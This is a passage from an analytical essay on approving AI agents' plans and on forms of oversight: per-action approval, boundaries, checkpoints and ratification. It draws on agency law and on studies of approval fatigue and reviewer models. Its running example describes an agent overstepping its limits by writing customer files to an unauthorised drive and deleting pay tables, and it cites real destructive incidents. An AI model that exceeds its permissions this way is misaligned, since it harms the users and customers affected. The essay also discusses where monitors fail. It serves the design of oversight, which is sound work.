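Patients also have protection if their trust is misplaced. A surgeon has passed examinations, works in view of colleagues and can lose the right to practise. Kolt (2026) treats discretionary authority and loyalty as central problems with AI agents, and warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well when an agent makes decisions that people can't interpret, at great speed and on a large scale. An employee who would notice a human assistant copying files to the wrong drive over several days may have no chance to notice an agent that does it in four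 minutes.

Approval of someone's judgment also has limits. A patient who trusts a surgeon to deal with whatever is wrong in her abdomen has not agreed to surgery on her ear. The American Law Institute's rules are stricter for conduct that would otherwise break an agent's duty of loyalty, such as using the principal's property for someone else's benefit. Consent to such conduct counts only if it covers a specific act, or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The agent must also have disclosed the important facts that it knew or should have known, unless the principal already knew them or didn't want to hear them.

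Approving an agent's judgment therefore covers more than approving its plan, but it rests on different evidence. Approving the plan does not also approve the judgment. The next section compares forms of approval that try to cover more than the plan.

### When the plan itself is the mistake

Approval can also go wrong when the agent does exactly what it said. Even if the agent is honest, the archive has plenty of room and every command works, the employee may have approved a bad plan. King Midas had the same problem when he got his wish for everything he touched to turn to gold, because he hadn't considered that this would include his food.

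People often make less dramatic versions of this mistake. The employee may judge the plan by how many gigabytes it frees, because that figure is easy to defend to a manager, and overlook that the design team uses the old files for reference. They may be reluctant to look for problems after spending a week arguing for the clean-up. Or they may fail to ask a question they would have immediately recognized as important if anyone had raised it.

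A plan can be bad even when a well-informed employee has honestly approved it, because approval at ten o'clock on Monday is only one sign of what the employee wants. What they have protected in the past, what they would say after a month of using the new arrangement, and what their colleagues need also matter, and an approved plan can do badly on all three.

Training could make plans with unnoticed flaws more common without making any agent dishonest. Suppose an agent can think of 100 plans for a job, and five of them have a serious flaw that the employee won't notice. If the agent chose at random, it would propose a flawed plan 5% of the time. But suppose the flawed plans look faster because they skip a tedious check, and developers have trained the agent to propose whatever people are most likely to approve. It may then propose a flawed plan nearly every time. Every sentence in the plan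 could be true, and the agent need not have thought about misleading anyone. The training would have favoured plans that appeal to people, even when other plans would serve them better.

An honest agent could help the employee look for such flaws. The employee might ask, "What would I regret not having asked you?" This question is better than most because the employee can ask it without knowing where the problem is. But to answer it well, the agent has to know what the employee cares about. No short answer can correct every false impression, so the agent must decide which ones matter. An agent that gives too little weight to the design team's needs can answer sincerely without mentioning them.

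The danger is greatest when a plan contains a step such as "learn more, then decide what to delete". The employee who approves this step approves a procedure without knowing what the agent will delete. Whatever the agent deletes after some reading will fit the description, so it can't depart from the step in any obvious way.

Suppose the agent starts by treating files as old if nobody has opened them for a year. It learns that this won't free enough space, so it reduces the limit to six months, then a month, then a week. Each change follows from what it has learned. But the agent would have reached the same result if the employee had started with a limit of two years, or five. It has discarded the employee's view of which files are old and kept only the aim of freeing space. To judge such a step, the employee would have to ask how the agent will decide and which of their wishes it will treat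 as fixed.

Approving a bad plan is a different problem from divergence and needs a different remedy. A program that compared every command with the plan would detect the copies on the shared drive, but it wouldn't flag a bad plan that the agent followed perfectly. Careful questions before approval might expose the bad plan, but they wouldn't stop another department from filling the archive overnight. An agent can even prevent the harm from a mistaken approval by departing from the plan, as when it discovers the payroll job halfway through and leaves the pay tables where they are.

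This worry is minor for much everyday work. An employee who approves a poor way of naming folders can rename them the next day. The worry becomes serious when a plan is hard to reverse, affects many people, or leaves important choices to a procedure that nobody has examined.

### Who is responsible for the harm

If an honest agent carries out an approved plan and harm follows, the company that sells the agent might say that the user approved the plan. O'Neill notes that institutions increasingly treat informed consent as protection against accusations and lawsuits. But a user can be responsible for more or less than they approved.

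An employer can be responsible for something it never approved. Under the American Law Institute's rules, employers are liable for negligence and other wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope includes assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. If a human assistant carelessly put customers' data on an open drive to finish the clean-up, the company could be liable to the customers even though nobody had authorised using the drive.

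An AI agent isn't legally an employee, but the reason for the rule fits it well. Dalley writes in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets people act through others while ensuring that they don't escape the consequences of their choices. A company that gains from leaving work to an agent shouldn't be able to pass the losses to its customers merely because the agent did something the company didn't expect.

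The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, takes a similar approach to contracts in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template for national legislation. Article 7 would not let a party disown an automated system's action solely because the outcome was unexpected. So if the agent bought more storage when the archive filled up, the company couldn't refuse to pay just because nobody had foreseen the purchase. Article 8 would protect the company in some cases, perhaps including an order for a thousand years of storage. The seller could not rely on the purchase if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it.

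These rules determine who is accountable to people outside the company. People inside it still have to decide who should have prevented the harm, which depends on what went wrong. Whoever failed to enter the auditors' request in the index bears much of the responsibility for the missing contracts. Responsibility for the files on the shared drive falls partly on whoever gave the agent's account access to it, and partly on the agent's developer if the developer knew that its agents tend to take such shortcuts and didn't warn customers. Blaming the agent may help engineers find the fault, but an agent can't pay compensation.

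The agent's honesty affects how much of this the employee is responsible for. If the agent had always planned to use the shared drive and wrote "archive" to win approval, the employee could say it had deceived them. If the plan was honest, the employee can still say they never approved the shared drive, but they did approve deleting the originals, which was the fifth step. If asking who used the files would have revealed the payroll job, the employee shares responsibility for the stopped payroll with whoever left the job undocumented.

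## Forms of approval that reach the execution

An employee who doesn't want to share the blame for a stopped payroll can approve something other than the plan. They could approve each action as the agent proposes it, or limit what the agent may touch, spend or delete. They could approve a conditional plan, which covers likely problems and sets checkpoints where the agent stops and a person decides whether it continues. Or they could decide afterwards whether to approve the result, which lawyers call ratification.

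Each would have dealt differently with the three divergences on the file server:

| What the employee approves | Contracts moved by mistake | Payroll stopped | Files put on the shared drive | Attention needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Missed | Missed | Missed | One reading |
| Each action | Caught if the employee knows about the auditors' request | Caught if the employee knows about the payroll job | Caught if the employee reads the address | Hundreds of decisions |
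| A boundary | Prevented if it protects the contracts | Prevented if it protects the pay tables | Prevented if the drive is outside it | Some thought beforehand, then a decision at each attempted crossing |
| A conditional plan | Caught if someone who knows about the request sees the list | Caught if the plan includes a search that finds the job | Caught if the agent has to stop when the archive is full | A longer reading and a few stops |
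| The result | Found when someone looks for the contracts | Found three weeks later | Found if the report names the drive | One inspection |

### What starts when a user accepts a plan

In current products, accepting a plan often changes what the software lets the agent do next. In Claude Code, one option for accepting a plan starts auto mode, in which a second model screens the agent's actions.

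According to Anthropic's documentation, what this option permits depends on the session. If auto mode isn't available, the option accepts edits automatically and also lets the agent move, copy and delete files in its working folder without asking. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, it turns off permission prompts for the rest of the session.

xAI's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for the programming agent Grok Build, describes a similar change. If the user had set the agent to approve its actions automatically, that setting returns when planning ends. During planning, only the editing tools are blocked, so a shell command can still change files before anyone has approved anything. In Salesforce's version, clicking "Approve Plan" switches to Agent mode and starts the execution. Salesforce's plans also include a list of non-goals, which tells the reader some of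 what the agent means to leave alone.

The permission a user gives this way can be much wider than the plan. Someone who approves a plan to archive old files may also let the agent delete any file in the folder with the same click. Auto mode is narrower, because the second model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request. By default, it also blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session and from running "terraform destroy", the command that deleted DataTalks.Club's platform.

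### Checking the plan and checking the actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people get better results by working on the plan, the execution or both. The 248 participants used an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. One group could edit the plan, another could correct or replace each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

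These are the average shares of tasks that ended with a correct result:

| | Agent executes automatically | Participant checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Participant can't edit the plan | 54% | 53% |
| Participant can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

The differences are too small to show that either kind of involvement helped overall. Participants also found the work more demanding when they had more to check.

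Three of the six original plans had faults, yet in the two groups that couldn't edit plans, 79% to 97% of participants trusted each faulty plan to produce a correct result. Editing repaired some faults. In a currency task, the original plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent left one of them out. Nobody succeeded with the original plan, but 10% to 13% of participants who could edit it did. But participants often made correct plans worse. The three plans that started with a perfect rating of 5 averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing.

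In one task, the agent had a correct plan for a trip to Japan but often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of participants got a correct result when the agent executed automatically, compared with 22% to 23% of those who could check each action. Reviewing the plan more carefully would not have exposed this mistake. Checking the actions exposed it to some participants, but most of those who could check still ended up with the wrong trip.

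GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and current agents would make fewer of these mistakes, but people may be no better at noticing the ones that remain.

### Approving each action

Approving every action gives the employee a chance to stop steps that weren't in the plan. On the file server, the employee would see the shared drive's address before the first file went there. Errors and side effects are harder to catch. For example, the command that deletes the pay tables looks like any other deletion and contains no reference to the payroll.

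A single action can also be as hard to judge as a whole plan. If the agent puts all nine hundred deletions into one script, the employee must judge nine hundred files in one decision. Grigorev knew that his agent was about to run "terraform destroy", but not which list of equipment it would use.

If the agent asks about each deletion separately, users may not read every request carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans they see, but plans are also more likely to need changes than routine commands are.

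Better evidence comes from an experiment for which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

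Auto mode's second model blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, and the testers were not risking their own files. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how well the second model would recognise a harmless-looking deletion of pay tables.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

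Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. Some users stop looking altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. A strict approval rule can therefore leave an agent with fewer limits than a looser rule that people are willing to keep.

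Frequent approval also causes delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for permission. Suppose a job has 60 ten-second steps, and the employee takes four minutes to approve each one. Ten minutes of work then takes more than four hours, and for many jobs the employee would do better without the agent.

### Setting a boundary

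A boundary reduces the number of decisions by letting the agent work freely inside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls for Codex. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system, limits what the agent can touch, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but a separate reviewing agent handled them instead. It approved 713 and refused seven. The acting agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so the user had to answer only three requests.

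The reviewing agent makes mistakes too. In a test with artificial examples of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, it refused 90.3% of the actions it should have refused. It also reviews only actions that need to leave the sandbox. If the pay tables are inside the sandbox, the agent being reviewed can delete them without review, which will stop the payroll.

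People who set their own boundaries don't always use them to make decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

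One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Automated review first | Participant's own rules |
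|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules blocked the least. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The difference from the automated-review group was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

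Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent tried to act, and they then usually said yes. They individually approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group; only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every request to read private information was an overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the day's work, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it.

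It isn't clear why people approved more when they had written the rules. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions. The comparison is also uneven, because this group saw only the actions that their rules had sent back to them. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, but the original randomised sample gave a similar result. The whole day was a simulation, so nobody could lose money.

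Even the group that reviewed every action let through 40% of the overreach. That is still much better than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and made only 18 decisions. At their average of about eight seconds per action, reviewing nine hundred separate deletions would take two hours.

A boundary also has to last for the whole run. In Claude Code, a user can write "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", and the second model will block matching actions until the user lifts the restriction. According to Anthropic, the agent can't lift it by deciding for itself that a condition has been met. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, so it can disappear when the software shortens the text. Yue believed this had happened to her instruction about emails. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when the user needs a guarantee.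 On the file server, the equivalent is an account that can't write to the shared drive.

### The file-server plan, rewritten

A boundary keeps the agent off the shared drive but doesn't tell it what to do when the archive is full. The employee could combine the two by attaching these limits to the plan:

- Copy files only to the archive.
- Delete only originals that are on the approved list and have a verified copy.
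- Spend no money and change nobody's access.
- Leave the archive copies in place after the job.

The six steps then become:

1. List the files that nobody has opened for a year, and leave out those in the index.
2. Search this server's scheduled jobs for any that use the listed files. Leave those files out and report the jobs. Name any computers whose jobs you couldn't check.
3. **Stop.** Show the list by folder, so that the employee can send it to the people responsible. Continue only with the folders they approve.
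4. Copy the files to the archive. If it fills up, stop and ask.
5. Verify each copy. If one is damaged, copy the file once more, and if that fails, keep the original and report it.
6. **Stop.** Report how many files you will delete and anything that has changed since the first stop. After approval, delete the originals and report where every file went.

If anything else happens that would need permission on its own, the agent has to stop and ask.

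The person responsible for the legal folder would probably recognise the contracts when the agent first stops. The search would find the payroll job if the job runs on this server. If it runs on another computer, the employee at least learns that nobody has checked there. When the archive fills up, the agent has to ask, and if it tries to use the shared drive anyway, it will fail because its account lacks permission.

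Some problems would still get through. The person responsible for the legal folder may be new and not know about the auditors' request. The final instruction also works only if the agent recognises which surprises need permission. But the employee now makes two planned decisions, each with information that wasn't available when the work began. The longer plan takes more time to read, but far less than nine hundred requests would.

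### How often to stop

An employee can also set checkpoints at regular intervals. If a run has 60 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a deviation, the chance of at least one deviation is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

Suppose one deviation occurs, and it is equally likely at any step. If the employee reviews the work only at the end, the agent takes between 0 and 59 further steps before anyone can notice, or 29.5 on average. With a review every ten steps, it takes between 0 and 9, or 4.5 on average. With a review every g steps, the average is (g − 1)/2.

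More reviews also cost more time. If each review takes five minutes and each further step takes ten minutes to undo, these are the averages for a run with one deviation:

| Steps between reviews | Further steps after the deviation | Minutes reviewing | Minutes undoing | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 29.5 | 5 | 295 | 300 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 15 | 95 | 110 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| 5 | 2 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
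| 1 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

With these invented figures, checking every step is as wasteful as checking only at the end. In the 55% of runs with no deviation, the employee who reviews every ten steps spends half an hour and finds nothing.

The figures in the table hold only if every review finds the deviation. If the employee has only a 50% chance of noticing it at each review, the average number of further steps rises from 4.5 to 11.2 with reviews every ten steps. An employee who is tired of reviewing might do better with fewer checkpoints and more time for each.

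More frequent reviews don't help if the step that departs from the plan can't be undone. If the agent puts customers' addresses on an open drive at step 23, a review after step 30 finds the problem sooner than one after step 60, but contractors may already have read them. The employee therefore needs a checkpoint before any step that is hard to undo, wherever it comes in the run, so the rewritten plan stops before the deletions rather than after every tenth copy.

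### Approving the result

In the law of agency, ratification means accepting an act that someone has already done on one's behalf without authority. It normally binds a person only if they knew the important facts. An employee who reads "400 gigabytes are free" and replies "great, thanks" has not ratified the use of the shared drive, because that message didn't mention it.

Several products support this kind of review. Claude Code has a mode that accepts edits automatically, which Anthropic recommends for users who would rather review the changes afterwards. Cursor lets users restore their files to an earlier point in the conversation. When the work doesn't match what the user wanted, Cursor recommends reverting the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, which it says is often faster than correcting the agent partway.

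Judging the result has an advantage over every other form of approval, because the employee can look at what happened. A single inspection can reveal an error, a side effect or an improvised step. But it can't reveal a payroll failure that is still three weeks away, and the employee can't unsend an email by rolling back files.

A good outcome can also make a bad decision look acceptable. If no contractor happened to open the shared drive, the employee may be glad of the free space and not object. They can reasonably accept what the agent did this time without permitting it again, but they need to tell the agent so. Similarly, Claude Code's auto mode treats a user's approval of a blocked action as covering only that action, unless the user grants standing permission.

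### When approving the plan is enough

For many jobs, reading the plan is enough, such as when an employee asks an agent to rename the files in one folder and a backup exists. A five-step job with a 1% chance of deviation at each step goes entirely to plan about 95% of the time, and the employee can fix any deviations in a few minutes.

The job should be short, so the agent has few chances to depart from the plan. Its actions should be reversible, including their effects on other people. The surroundings should be familiar enough that someone would know if a payroll job depended on the folder. A short job on an unfamiliar server can still be dangerous, since a single request deleted PocketOS's data.

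For the easiest of these jobs, xAI and Cursor recommend skipping the plan. xAI's examples are obvious bug fixes, renames and formatting, and Cursor's are quick changes and tasks the user has done many times. Approving a plan is most useful when the employee isn't sure what the agent should do but could easily undo whatever it does. This is true of redesigning part of a program, if the programmers keep every earlier version. They can reject a bad design before the agent spends hours on it, and undo anything unexpected the agent does while carrying out the plan.

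When the work is hard to reverse, the employee needs more than a good plan. Even in the announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.
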